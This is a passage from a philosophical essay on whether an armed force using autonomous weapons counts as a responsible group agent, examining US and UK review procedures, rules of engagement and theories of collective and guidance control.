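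Next, test engineers and military test units must show, under the directive, that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. A test result becomes the force's when the responsible test authority accepts it. Figures from the manufacturer's brochure and demonstrations for visiting generals do not count as test results, although a hurried programme may well treat them as such. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had asked to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two thirds.

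Then the drone needs senior approval, which is the distinctive American step. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is a military officer, must all agree before formal development. In a second review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that protect crewed bases and ships from incoming fire. The 2023 revision added systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Our drone searches for targets without a supervisor, so no exemption covers it. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments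 or target sets change substantially. An office that added pickup trucks to the drone's targets in a routine software patch would therefore be acting without authority, even if each engineer had followed instructions.

Outsiders can check that the rule exists, but not that a given drone has the required signatures. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that no weapon had had to go through senior review by March 2019. Nobody may have proposed a weapon that needed it, or programmes may keep their weapons just inside an exemption. DefenseScoop also reported that in 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

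Once the drone reaches a theatre of war, rules of engagement apply. The president or the defence secretary approves the basic rules and commanders pass them down. In American practice, a subordinate commander may generally make them stricter but not looser. So a colonel acts for the force when forbidding the drone near a village, but not when telling crews to treat every lorry as an armoured vehicle. Rules written for pilots can also be unclear when applied to a drone. If a rule allows an attack only after positive identification of the target, somebody has to decide before launch whether a classification by the drone's software counts as identification. If a contractor's technician decides this by default, the force has let the technician change its rules of engagement.

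The staff then fit the drone into the targeting cycle. Under long-standing US doctrine, they work from the commander's objectives, develop and rank targets, match weapons to them, get the commander's decision, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the result. This cycle was made for targets that somebody has listed in advance. With our drone, the commander approves a class of target and an area, which in effect means approving a rule for picking targets. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian outlet's account of a Bloomberg report, describes a 2026 revision of the targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role. The account is second-hand, but it is reason enough not to assume that older manuals are current.

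Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example that shows how approval given at launch can fail to cover a later attack. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the approval covered "that formation", it seems the drones may not hunt the tanks one by one. If it covered "tanks in this box", they may. If nobody wrote down which it was, there may be no fact about whether the force authorised the attack on a given tank.

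The commander records such things in the weapon's settings. For our drone, the settings might limit attacks to tanks and armoured personnel carriers, within a box of ten kilometres by four, from dawn until eight o'clock. These settings are the force's if the commander holds delegated authority to attack targets of that kind and stays within both the rules of engagement and the limits on which the senior officials based their approval. An operator who widens the box by two kilometres because nothing has turned up has no such authority. It also matters who may change the mode. Just Security mentions Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly run a whole mission alone, though the operator makes the final decision on each attack. Dumouchel (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes the older Aegis ship-defence system. Its crews normally authorise each launch, but it has a "casualty"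 mode designed on the assumption that the operator is out of action. As with the South Korean turret and its password, a procedure restrains the weapon, so a competent force has a rule about who may relax that procedure.

The last step is activation. An operator launches the drone on a valid order, so the launch is an act of the force. French's structure does not make the strikes that follow acts of the force, because it covers only the acts of people in posts, and a drone holds no post. The simplest solution is to treat the strikes as results of the launch, just as a shell landing is a result of firing it. By launching the drone with those settings, the force attacked whatever the settings covered. If the drone leaves its set area and hits a tractor, the force caused that but did not intend it, although it may have been careless.

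Whether a strike is an act of the force is often clearer than which individual carried it out. Dumouchel notes that with remotely piloted drones it is uncertain whether only the supervising officer or also the pilot can authorise a strike, and even less certain who makes the final decision. The pilot fires while a sensor operator holds the laser on the target, and some drone pilots have been contractors. These matters can remain unclear even when the strike is plainly attributable to the force.

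The law covers more acts than French's account does. Under the same 1977 protocol, a state at war is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, including acts against orders, so the farmer may have a claim over the sergeant's attack on the tractor. That rule exists to compensate victims. It doesn't show that the air force attacked the tractor in the sense that matters for control, and a force that controlled its drones badly could fully satisfy the rule by paying compensation.

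### How Britain does it

Britain's published procedure has much the same parts, arranged differently. Britain must review its weapons because it is a party to the 1977 protocol. According to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), a single team of military lawyers from the three services conducts the reviews for all of them. The lawyers give formal written advice at set points in the purchase of a weapon. They consider specific treaty bans, unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon can be used discriminately, damage to the environment, and where the law seems to be heading.

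The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 directive on dependable AI requires each main branch of the ministry to name a senior officer who answers for its use of AI. Britain has no counterpart to the American panel of three that deals only with autonomous weapons.

On paper, the British approach sets a limit, and the American one names the officials who can approve exceptions. The American approach is easier to check against French's test, because an evaluator can ask whether the three officials signed. For a British weapon, the evaluator would have to ask who decides what human involvement is appropriate in the context, and whether anybody outside the project can overrule that person. Many other armed forces publish neither kind of rule. They may still have such rules,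 but outsiders have to rely on what happens after unauthorised launches, if any become known.

### Is an armed force an institutional moral agent?

French's structure tells us which acts belong to an organisation. The international relations scholar Toni Erskine asks what sort of organisation could have duties and bear blame for those acts. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, suggests that a collective is an "institutional moral agent" if it has five features:

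- a corporate identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities
- a decision-making structure that can commit the group to something some or all of its members don't favour, and through which the group can reflect on its reasons for acting
- mechanisms that turn the group's decisions into action
- an identity over time
- a conception of itself as a unit

Identity over time is the easiest condition for an armed force to meet. The British Army's Coldstream Guards, for example, have existed since 1650. A force's corporate identity and its ability to outvote its members follow from the procedures in the first test, at least if it actually uses them.

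An armed force may not conceive of itself as a unit, even if it has flags and parades, because its soldiers' loyalty may lie with their regiment or service. If a country's navy and air force each buy autonomous weapons partly to keep the money from the other, the group that conceives of itself as a unit may be the individual service rather than the armed force being evaluated.

Autonomous weapons most affect the mechanisms that turn a force's decisions into action. A drone executes its settings more faithfully than a lieutenant would, but it never questions them, which would have mattered to the village police patrol. Erskine argues that the drone is not itself a moral agent within the force, because present machines cannot reflect on their own programming and revise it. That leaves the organisation to do the reflecting, and whether armed forces do any is the subject of the third test.

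Erskine's examples of institutional moral agents are most states, multinational companies and NGOs, and, at least for a time, intergovernmental bodies. An armed force is part of a state, which revives the earlier worry that the force is only the state's instrument. Erskine also points out that an agent can be blamed for a particular act only if it was free to act otherwise, which suggests a division. When a government orders its force to invade, the force has little choice, and the war is the state's act. But governments seldom choose the size of a drone's search box, and the force's claim to be an agent in its own right is strongest for decisions of that sort.

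### Objections from Donaldson and Velasquez

Thomas Donaldson, in *Corporations and Morality* (1982), accepts that a decision structure may show intention but denies that intention is enough for moral accountability. A cat crouching in front of a mouse hole intends to catch the mouse, but nobody holds it morally accountable. So French's argument, even if sound, shows only that an armed force can have intentions, which is not enough to make it morally accountable.

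This is right, and French's critics were surely justified in using it against the claim in his title that companies are moral persons. He later preferred to call them moral actors. Donaldson leaves open that organisations can be moral agents, but he sets two further conditions. The organisation must be able to use moral reasons in deciding what to do, and its decision process must control its policies and rules as well as its outward acts. The documents are relevant to the second condition. A department that can rewrite its own directive controls its rules, whereas a headquarters that can choose targets every night but can't alter the target profile its drones arrived with does not control the rule that matters most. Whether moral reasons play any part in the choice requires a separate test.

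Manuel Velasquez makes a more radical objection in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). It goes roughly as follows.

Premise 1: An agent is morally responsible for an act only if the agent forms the intention to do it and carries it out by moving a body that the agent directly controls.

The second premise is that an organisation has no body and acts only through its members, who, unlike limbs, have minds of their own.

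Conclusion: Moral responsibility for what an organisation "does" belongs to the members who did it, and never to the organisation.

Velasquez also worries that, in practice, blaming the organisation lets the guilty individuals hide behind it while the punishment falls on colleagues who did nothing.

One objection to the first premise is that people often act through the bodies of others. We say that a general took the town even if the general spent the day in a tent forty kilometres away. Velasquez can answer that the plan at least originated in the general's mind, whereas the army had no mind but the general's. The dispute then shifts from bodies to whether the organisation has intentions of its own, which was the first test. Someone who rejected List's thin sense of intention there has no reason to count the act as the army's here.

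In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit replies that although a person carries out each act, the group still plays a part. When boiling water cracks a closed flask, a particular molecule breaks the glass, but if it had missed, another would have broken it because the water was boiling. Likewise, an officer launches the drone, but if that officer had been on leave, the next one on the roster would have launched it with the same settings. An evaluator can therefore ask whether the launch would have happened whoever was on duty. If so, the force's structure explains it, but if only this captain would have sent a drone into that valley, Velasquez's description fits better.

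Roles strengthen the reply a little. Erskine quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who says that people who take on roles "acquire capacities that they would not naturally have had". But Ludwig's account of status roles already allows for such capacities without a group agent, so Velasquez could accept them too.

Velasquez's practical worry seems to me the strongest part of his case, but it is compatible with French's theory and counts only against careless uses of it. The launch can be both the air force's act and the captain's. Directive 3000.09 requires the individuals who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. Erskine also holds people responsible for their own contributions to what the institution does. Autonomous weapons also create a problem for Velasquez's own position. The only bodily movement behind the bombing of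 the surrendering soldiers was the launch, and if responsibility has to start there, his view may lead back to the responsibility gap.

### Where the force ends

The chart also helps settle who is inside the agent. French's account draws the boundary around acts that people perform in certain roles. This gives better answers than drawing it around people, with everyone in uniform counted as in and everyone else as out.

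Civilian leaders can act as part of the force. An American president is commander-in-chief, and NSPM-11 describes a chain of command that runs "from our democratic process through civilian and military leadership" to the troops. In August 2015 a British drone killed a British member of Islamic State in Syria after the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, had authorised the strike. Fallon acted within the chain of command when he made that decision, but not when he gave a speech to a party conference. A legislature is normally outside the force, because it sets the force's budget and laws without deciding anything in its name. This can be useful, because a legislature can set rules that the force can't change. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would put the review under Directive 3000.09 into law, require records of how each weapon selects targets and create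 a repository of failures and near misses. The department can rewrite its own directive at any time, but it couldn't rewrite the law.

Other parts of the same state can also lie outside. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. If the CIA and the air force flew the same model over the same province, only the air force's strikes would have gone through the steps above. The distinction is of no use to a victim, and a state could avoid its own rules by moving the drones from the air force to the CIA. An evaluator should therefore ask whose rules governed the launch as well as who owned the aircraft.

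Allies are usually separate agents acting jointly. In coalition air campaigns, each country commonly keeps a senior officer, known as the red card holder, in the operations centre to refuse missions on its behalf. If that officer allows a mission, the strike becomes an act of that country's force, even if someone else supplied the target. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch had approved the mission, but in 2025 a Dutch commission of inquiry criticised them for relying heavily on American intelligence about the target. Autonomous weapons could make it harder to separate the allies' acts, because every ally's drones would rely on the same shared target library in every attack, and there would be no particular moment at which an officer could refuse.

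Units that buy and adapt their own drones pose the reverse problem, since their people are plainly inside the force but their weapons may not be. Ukrainian units have bought drones with donated money and refitted them in their own workshops since 2022. In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave colonels and navy captains the authority to buy and test small drones, including 3D-printed prototypes. A colonel's purchase under that authority is therefore the force's act. But a corporal who loads new target-recognition software onto a bought drone has arguably made a new weapon, and no colonel can provide the legal review and senior approval that a new autonomous weapon requires.

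If a force insists on every step for every modification, it will probably lose its drones to enemy jamming before the changes are approved. In *Winning by the Rules*, an article on weapons reviews, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. One workable compromise would be to approve in advance the kinds of change a unit may make, such as a new radio or a different battery, but not let it alter the list of targets. If a headquarters knows that its units alter the target list, sends them the parts and rewards the results, it has adopted the practice under the test of actual policy, and it cannot claim that the corporal acted on his own when something goes wrong.

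#### Suppliers

A supplier's acts do not ordinarily count as acts of the force. The firm that makes an artillery shell, for example, takes no part in firing it. The case for excluding the supplier is weaker with software, because the firm may keep changing the weapon after the sale. Suppose the maker of our drone sends out an update overnight, and the drone now counts some tractors as armoured vehicles. If the force tests the update and accepts it, the change counts as the force's act. If the update installs itself, an engineer with no post in the force has changed whom the force attacks, and nobody in the force decided on the change.

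A supplier may also limit how the force uses its product. Just Security traces part of the current debate to a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over uses of its model Claude, including in fully autonomous weapons. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow Claude's use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. NSPM-11, issued in June, directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the troops depend on, or disable it, or materially modify it without the federal government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

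A company that states in advance what its product is not for restricts the force from outside, as a neighbouring country does by refusing to let the force's aircraft fly over. The force can go elsewhere, and whatever it then does is its own act. A company that can switch off or alter a system in the middle of an operation shares control of that operation, although the chart doesn't show it. Elon Musk's refusal in 2022 to extend satellite coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack with sea drones lay somewhere between these two cases. French's account supports the memorandum's concern about the power to intervene during an operation, because a force whose weapons change without its knowledge is not the author of what they do.

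This does not show that the memorandum secures control. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals exercising authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective", which leaves suppliers out. But preventing the supplier from interfering with the software does not give anyone in that succession an understanding of it, and a company's refusal may be the only warning a commander gets that a model is unfit for the job. The memorandum also requires the federal government to approve modifications, and that approval could come from a contracting officer who has never seen the weapon fly. To meet French's test, the force needs a named post with the competence to accept or reject an update.

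#### The military-industrial complex

If suppliers have so much influence, perhaps the agent is larger than the armed force. Taylor argued in 2021 that there will not always be an individual responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, and proposed assigning responsibilities to the group agents within the military-industrial complex and to the complex as a whole. He thinks this may close the responsibility gap, or at least reduce its bad effects, and that autonomous weapons may then be permissible in more cases than critics such as Sparrow allow.

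The claim that the complex contains group agents fits the account above. An armed force and an arms manufacturer both have organizational charts and recognition rules, so each can make decisions that count as its own. By French's criteria, the complex as a whole looks more like an aggregate, even though its members are conglomerates. Nobody can sign on its behalf, it has no procedure for deciding to withdraw a drone, and a firm can join or leave it without anyone's permission.

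That is an objection to treating a strike as the complex's own act, but a weaker objection to giving the complex responsibilities. We can tell strangers on a beach that they ought to organise themselves to rescue a swimmer, though they are not yet an agent, and we could tell a country's armed forces and manufacturers to set up a joint body with the power to ground a faulty weapon. That body would pass French's test. Until it exists, an evaluator will learn more by examining each organisation separately and checking the links between them, for instance whether a fault report from a drone unit reaches the firm that wrote the software, and whether somebody at each end has a duty to act on it.

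### Signs of failure

The clearest sign that a weapon's acts are not the force's own is that nobody can say who approved what. An evaluator can pick one strike and ask for the legal review of the software version used, the approval of the target type, the order and the settings. Missing paperwork in one case may be an accident. But if officers regularly issue the approval a week after the strike, the force is using its recognition rules to claim whatever happened as its own act.

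Empty posts are another sign, because an organisation chart can look complete when half its posts are vacant. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office the Pentagon picked in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. It is doubtful that three people can read as many forms as they can sign.

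The American organisation chart is also changing quickly. Hegseth used a memo to create a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's top leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). The department plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters by 1 October 2027 and wants to nominate a commander by 7 January (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to an internal memo, if Congress doesn't legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". An update to Directive 3000.09 is pending, and the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) has written to Hegseth with concerns that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement.

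A single headquarters for drones might stop two commands from releasing them over the same district under different rules, but the months of transition carry a risk. The old office may stop checking changes to target lists because a new command is about to take over the job, before the new command has hired people to do it. Meanwhile, the drones keep flying and the software keeps changing. A force in that position can ask who currently has the authority to refuse an update, and when that person last did so.

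## Third test: can the force recognise reasons and act on them?

Donaldson's cat has an aim and acts on it. An armed force may be no better able than the cat to recognise that a strike would be wrong, even if someone signs for every strike. To tell whether it is, we need an account of what acting on reasons, including moral reasons, involves. Writers on autonomous weapons have borrowed the account that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for individual people. Their *Responsibility and Control* (1998) examines what sort of control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it.

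Their answer is guidance control, which a person has over an action if the action comes from the person's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, a habit, or an urge that a hypnotist has planted.

### Guidance control in one person

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate Fischer and Ravizza's theory with the example of somebody, here called Maria, who buys a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. She is receptive to reasons if she can recognise that some fact counts for or against buying. Fischer and Ravizza require her to be regularly receptive, which means that there must be possible situations in which she has sufficient reason not to buy, the same kind of mechanism is at work, and she recognises the reason. A price of $5 million would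 be such a reason. Those situations must also form an understandable pattern. If Maria would recognise that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is, we should hesitate to hold her responsible even for buying at $50. Some of the reasons she can recognise must be moral, for example that she has promised the money to a friend who needs medicine.

Reactivity is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices. Fischer and Ravizza require much less of it than of the capacity to recognise reasons. There need be only one possible situation in which Maria recognises a sufficient reason not to buy, moral or otherwise, and for that reason doesn't buy. So if she remembers her promise and buys the ticket anyway, she is still responsible, provided that she wouldn't have bought it at $5 million. This difference makes sense because we ordinarily blame people who know better and do wrong anyway.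 If people were responsible only when they acted on every moral reason they recognised, all of these wrongdoers would be excused.

The mechanism must also be Maria's own. As *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) summarises this condition, she has to see herself as the agent of the behaviour it produces. The urge the hypnotist gave her does not meet this condition, because she would disown it if she knew where it came from.

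Fischer and Ravizza look at the mechanism that produces an act, rather than at everything the person could have done, partly because of a puzzle by Harry Frankfurt. List (2023) retells it in *Do group agents have free will?* Jones has a brain implant that will make him do X if he doesn't choose to. He chooses X by himself, so the implant never acts. Jones could not have avoided doing X, yet most people would hold him responsible. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, he is responsible because his ordinary deliberation, which responds to reasons, produced the act.

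### The same test on a headquarters

In an armed force, the mechanism is the procedure that led to the strike. Most large headquarters have at least two, a slow one for planned attacks and a quick one for targets that may soon disappear. Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated, so evidence that the slow procedure takes account of lawyers' objections is not evidence about a strike made under the quick one.

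Suppose a cell of four people on the night shift releases searching drones over a district at two in the morning. An evaluator can keep the cell the same and change one fact at a time: fog is coming in, an aid convoy has arranged to cross the district before dawn, a local enemy commander has offered to surrender, or a friendly patrol is lost there. For each change, the evaluator should ask whether the cell would have learned of it before the launch and, if so, whether it would have acted differently. If the cell would hold the drones for the patrol but has no access to the aid agencies' movement plans, it is receptive to some reasons but not others.

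We mostly have to imagine how a person would respond to different reasons, but a force leaves better evidence. Its records contain pairs of cases that differ in one respect, and it runs exercises in which the directors feed in invented events, known as injects. An evaluator could ask for an inject saying that a school with forty pupils has reopened in the search area, and time how long it takes someone to redraw the area. Repeating the exercise with four hundred pupils would show whether the number changes the response.

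The records also show whether we can understand the pattern. Suppose a headquarters refuses a strike in which it expects twelve civilian deaths, and an hour later approves one in which it expects fifteen. The pattern makes sense if the approved target was a launcher about to fire on a city. But if the estimate of fifteen arrived as a scanned page, and the commander's screen displays only typed figures, then the headquarters treated twelve deaths as a reason to refuse and failed to register fifteen, which makes no sense as a way of weighing civilian harm.

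A force can fail the ownership condition too. If its officers can only refer people to the vendor when asked why a drone attacked lorries, the force has not taken the process as its own. A force that owns the process explains what the drone did by citing the settings the force chose, investigates under its own rules and accepts that it is the right body to complain to.

### Blind spots

Todd and Tognazzini have a counterexample to the theory. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he can't see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. Tony seems to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's definition, since nobody's receptivity is perfect and his covers nearly everyone. But it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see.

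Fischer and Ravizza might reply that Tony's pattern is too strange to count as understandable, but then he is not responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that it hurts her. They could also say that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all, but the problem returns if we imagine a Tony who cannot recognise pain as a reason but is sensitive to all others. The most promising repair Todd and Tognazzini consider is to require that the agent could have recognised the reason that was actually present.

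This matters more for armed forces than for people, because forms and databases create blind spots of this kind. Under a method of counting that American officials described to reporters in 2012, any man of military age in a strike zone was a combatant unless intelligence proved otherwise after his death. An office that counts this way can be scrupulous about women and children and still have no way to register that it has killed a male farmer. Evidence that it is generally sensitive to civilian deaths doesn't show that it could recognise the reason not to kill him. So an evaluator looking at a particular strike should start from the reason against it and ask whether anyone could have recognised that reason.

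Tony did not choose to be unable to recognise your pain. But an armed force designs its own forms, so if it can't recognise a reason today, that may be because somebody decided years ago not to include a box for it.

### What the collective theories add

Pettit worked out conditions for holding a group responsible in *Responsibility Incorporated*, and List and Pettit refined them in *Group Agency*. They apply to any agent, individual or collective:

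- Normative significance: the agent faces a choice between options that can be good or bad, right or wrong.
- Judgmental capacity: the agent has the understanding, and the access to evidence, that it needs to judge those options.
- Relevant control: the agent has the control it needs to choose between them.

Fischer and Ravizza more or less assume that the choice matters morally, but people in a large organisation can fail to notice that it does. Suppose an engineer lowers the confidence at which a drone's software reports a tank from 90 to 80 per cent and logs the change as tuning. The drone will now mistake more tractors for tanks and attack them. The choice mattered morally even if everyone in the room thought it was technical, and a force that sends such changes only to engineers never judges them as moral choices.

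Judgmental capacity requires more than thoughtful members, because in List and Pettit's view a group makes normative judgements only if normative questions are on its agenda. The targeting board from the first test had to judge whether the civilian harm was excessive. A board that voted only on whether the object was military and whether a drone was available would make no moral judgement, even if all three officers felt uneasy about the strike. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, also requires that the agent have the relevant information or at least reasonable access to it. An army whose radios have been jammed by the enemy may lack that access through no fault of its own. It has no such excuse if its own patrols had the information but it had given them no way to pass it to the drone unit.

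Pettit's reply to Velasquez supplies most of the argument for relevant control, since a group can control whether something is done by arranging for one member or another to do it.

Pettit later argued in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are fit to be held responsible for their actions because they are conversable agents, and conversable agents are fit to be held responsible. As List explains the word, we can challenge a conversable agent with normative reasons and get reasons back, which we can't do with a volcano or a dog. List holds that an organisation can meet this standard even if it responds only through its employees, as long as the organisation as a whole can respond. This suggests a simple test for an armed force. Someone could send it evidence that a strike killed the wrong people, then check whether the reply addresses the evidence and whether anybody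 in operations saw the letter. If the press office replies to such letters but never forwards them, the public is talking to the press office and not to the force.

Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, adds an account of where an organisation's reasons come from. She thinks commitments can form without anyone deciding on them, through the division of labour or through culture. In one of her examples, a company's new practices damage the environment. If one employee notices the damage and does nothing, the company hasn't discovered it. The company may also return to good practice without any employee intending it, as evidence of the damage piles up, costs grow, and people in different departments adjust piecemeal until the old habit is back.

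On Hess's account, an evaluator should look beyond written rules, because an army whose crews all hold fire when children are playing by a bridge is responding to a moral reason even if no order mentions children. Autonomous weapons weaken this sort of response. A new crew member picks up the habit within a month, but a drone will have it only if somebody notices it, describes it precisely enough for software, and has the authority to add it to the settings. Forces that rely most on their crews' good sense may lose the most responsiveness to moral reasons.

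### The channels that carry reasons

A force can respond to a reason only if the reason reaches someone who is allowed to act on it. The table traces five reasons through a force that uses the searching drone.

| Reason | Channel | Who can stop or change the operation | What would show that the channel is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer objects to the settings | Legal adviser's note to the commander | The commander, or a higher headquarters if the adviser can appeal to it | Advisers sign after the launch, or no note has changed anything in a year |
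| Somebody reports civilians nearby | Patrol radio, or a liaison office that aid agencies can phone | The duty officer, while the drone has a link | Reports wait for the morning shift |
| Trials show that the classifier fails in fog | Test unit's report to the operations staff | Whoever sets the launch limits, and the crew on the night | The limits mention wind and battery life but not visibility |
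| The rules of engagement do not fit the situation | Request to the headquarters that issued them | That headquarters | Requests to loosen the rules get answers in hours, and requests to tighten them take months |
| A soldier believes that an order is criminal | Refusal, and a report outside the chain of command | The soldier, and then an investigator | Soldiers who refuse lose their careers and nobody examines the order |

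A report of civilians is the hardest of these to handle. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a combatant who is correctly told that a person is a civilian but doesn't believe it because the information came through a channel the combatant distrusts. Such distrust can be reasonable. In another of Devitt's examples, an enemy feeds a tank crew false data showing people in front of the building they are aiming at. By chance, civilians are walking past, so the crew are right to hold fire, but they would have held fire even if the street had been empty. An enemy who knew the crew would respond this way could protect any building with a forged report. A force therefore can't believe every caller, but if it ignores all outside reports because some may be false, it is no longer receptive to the true ones. It can instead agree on call-back numbers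 with aid agencies beforehand, and treat an unconfirmed report as a reason to delay a strike, not to cancel it.

The length of time without a link also matters. If the drone searches for an hour without one, a report that arrives ten minutes after launch can't change what the drone does for the next fifty minutes. Devitt notes that people have long accepted something similar with older weapons, whose shots land even if the situation has changed since firing, but a shell is usually in the air for about a minute. A force can shorten the gap by flying the drone for fifteen minutes at a time, or by having it withdraw on its own. In Devitt's example, a drone normally relies on its camera, an operator and other intelligence together. If it loses communications and has only the camera, it may have to leave.

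#### Legal advisers

The 1977 protocol that requires weapons reviews also obliges its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders. The commander makes the decision, so an adviser's objection is a reason to consider but not a veto. American law also forbids officials to interfere with the independent advice that military lawyers give to commanders.

Autonomous weapons make the adviser's job harder. A lawyer reviewing an ordinary strike can look at an image of the building and ask who lives there, but there is no particular building to look at when the lawyer reviews the launch of a searching drone. To judge whether the expected harm is excessive, the lawyer needs to know how often the software errs in that terrain and roughly how many civilian vehicles will be there, and without those figures can check little more than the paperwork.

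The number of objections is a rough sign of whether the channel works. If a properly working legal office would object to about one launch in twenty, sixty launches in a row without an objection would happen by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. A run like that could still be innocent, since staff who know what the lawyer will say may drop doubtful launches early. The drafts would show whether they do.

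Advisers also have superiors and careers. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the US Army and Air Force, and said he didn't want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. A lieutenant colonel who advises a drone unit may conclude that raising legal objections could harm her career, even if no one ever interferes with her advice.

#### Changing the rules

Rules of engagement can't cover every situation, so armed forces have a procedure for asking the issuing headquarters to change them. NATO has standard messages for this. A unit in a quiet district might ask for permission to attack at longer range, or for a ban on releasing drones during the harvest, when farmers drive at night. An evaluator should compare how the headquarters treats these two kinds of request. If it approves wider permissions the same day but sends every proposed restriction to a working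 group, it responds to reasons, but mostly to reasons for attacking.

#### Refusing unlawful orders

According to the Red Cross's statement of customary law, every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. The US Defense Department's law of war manual gives the example of an order to fire on the shipwrecked. Refusal is the last way a force can act on reasons when all the others have failed, and it doesn't depend on the refuser's superiors.

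Refusal works badly as a safeguard with weapons that pick their own targets. Nobody could refuse to attack the surrendering column, because nobody was ordered to attack it. The order was to release a drone over a district, which was not manifestly unlawful. There are also fewer people who could refuse. If each soldier has a one in ten chance of refusing to take part in a massacre, and they decide independently, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one soldier in a squad of ten will refuse. For a crew of two, the chance is 19 per cent. Soldiers under pressure don't decide independently, and one refusal may not stop the others, so the chance that refusal prevents the massacre is probably lower than these figures in both cases, but a crew of two still offers fewer chances for someone to refuse.

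On the other hand, a force can build some refusals into the weapon. If a drone is programmed not to attack within 300 metres of a listed hospital, an angry commander cannot make it attack there unless someone else approves lifting the restriction. A squad of ten soldiers would not refuse as dependably. But soldiers can also refuse orders in situations that the weapon's designers did not foresee, which the restriction does not cover.

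### Obedience and civilian control

Hess considers the worry that corporations, governments and the military are "effectively puppets, dancing on strings controlled by external forces". An armed force looks like the clearest case, because its members have a legal duty to obey and a government directs the force as a whole.

A force whose lieutenants obeyed only when they felt like it would be less of an agent, so obedience by itself is no great obstacle to passing this test. It does damage when it also affects what people report. A sergeant who has learned never to contradict a captain will probably not mention that the drone keeps mistaking ploughs for guns. An armed force needs its people to report bad news as well as follow orders, and training them to follow orders can easily make them worse at reporting.

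Government control of the force is a more serious objection. Lampert (2021) describes the philosopher Applbaum's distinction between external and internal freedom. An agent has external freedom only if no one else controls its choice of ends, so an army under civilian control lacks it by design. Internal freedom is a matter of competence. The agent must be able to consider, to choose in the light of relevant reasons, and to act on its choice. The third test is about this competence, and a force could have all of it even though a minister decides which wars it fights.

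Frankfurt's Jones is a fair model of the force's relationship with the minister. Suppose a headquarters weighs its reasons and decides to attack a bridge, and the minister would have ordered the attack if it had decided otherwise. The minister never has to step in, so the attack comes from the force's own procedure. The case would be different if the minister dictated the drone's settings over the staff's objections. On Hess's account, a belief that outsiders impose on an organisation against its existing commitments isn't the organisation's belief, and she compares this to brainwashing or hypnosis. She thinks such imposition is rare in companies because a new chief executive normally has to negotiate changes within the existing structures. It may be more common in armed forces during wartime.

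List, in the article on free will, thinks that Hess's defence leaves out the ability to do otherwise, which many people believe free action requires. He argues that group agents can have this ability too, because an organisation sometimes has more than one course of action open to it. For an armed force, the evidence is how it has responded to orders it disliked. Chiefs of staff can advise against an operation, ask for the order in writing, propose a narrower one, or refuse if it is unlawful. If a force has done none of these in living memory, whatever the government asked of it, it begins to fit the description of a puppet.

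List also interprets Martin Luther's supposed remark that he could do no other as meaning that recanting was physically possible but would have betrayed everything he stood for. Similarly, when a force's officers say that they could never bomb a hospital, they are expressing a commitment rather than a lack of freedom, since they have the bombs to do it.

### Collectives have no feelings

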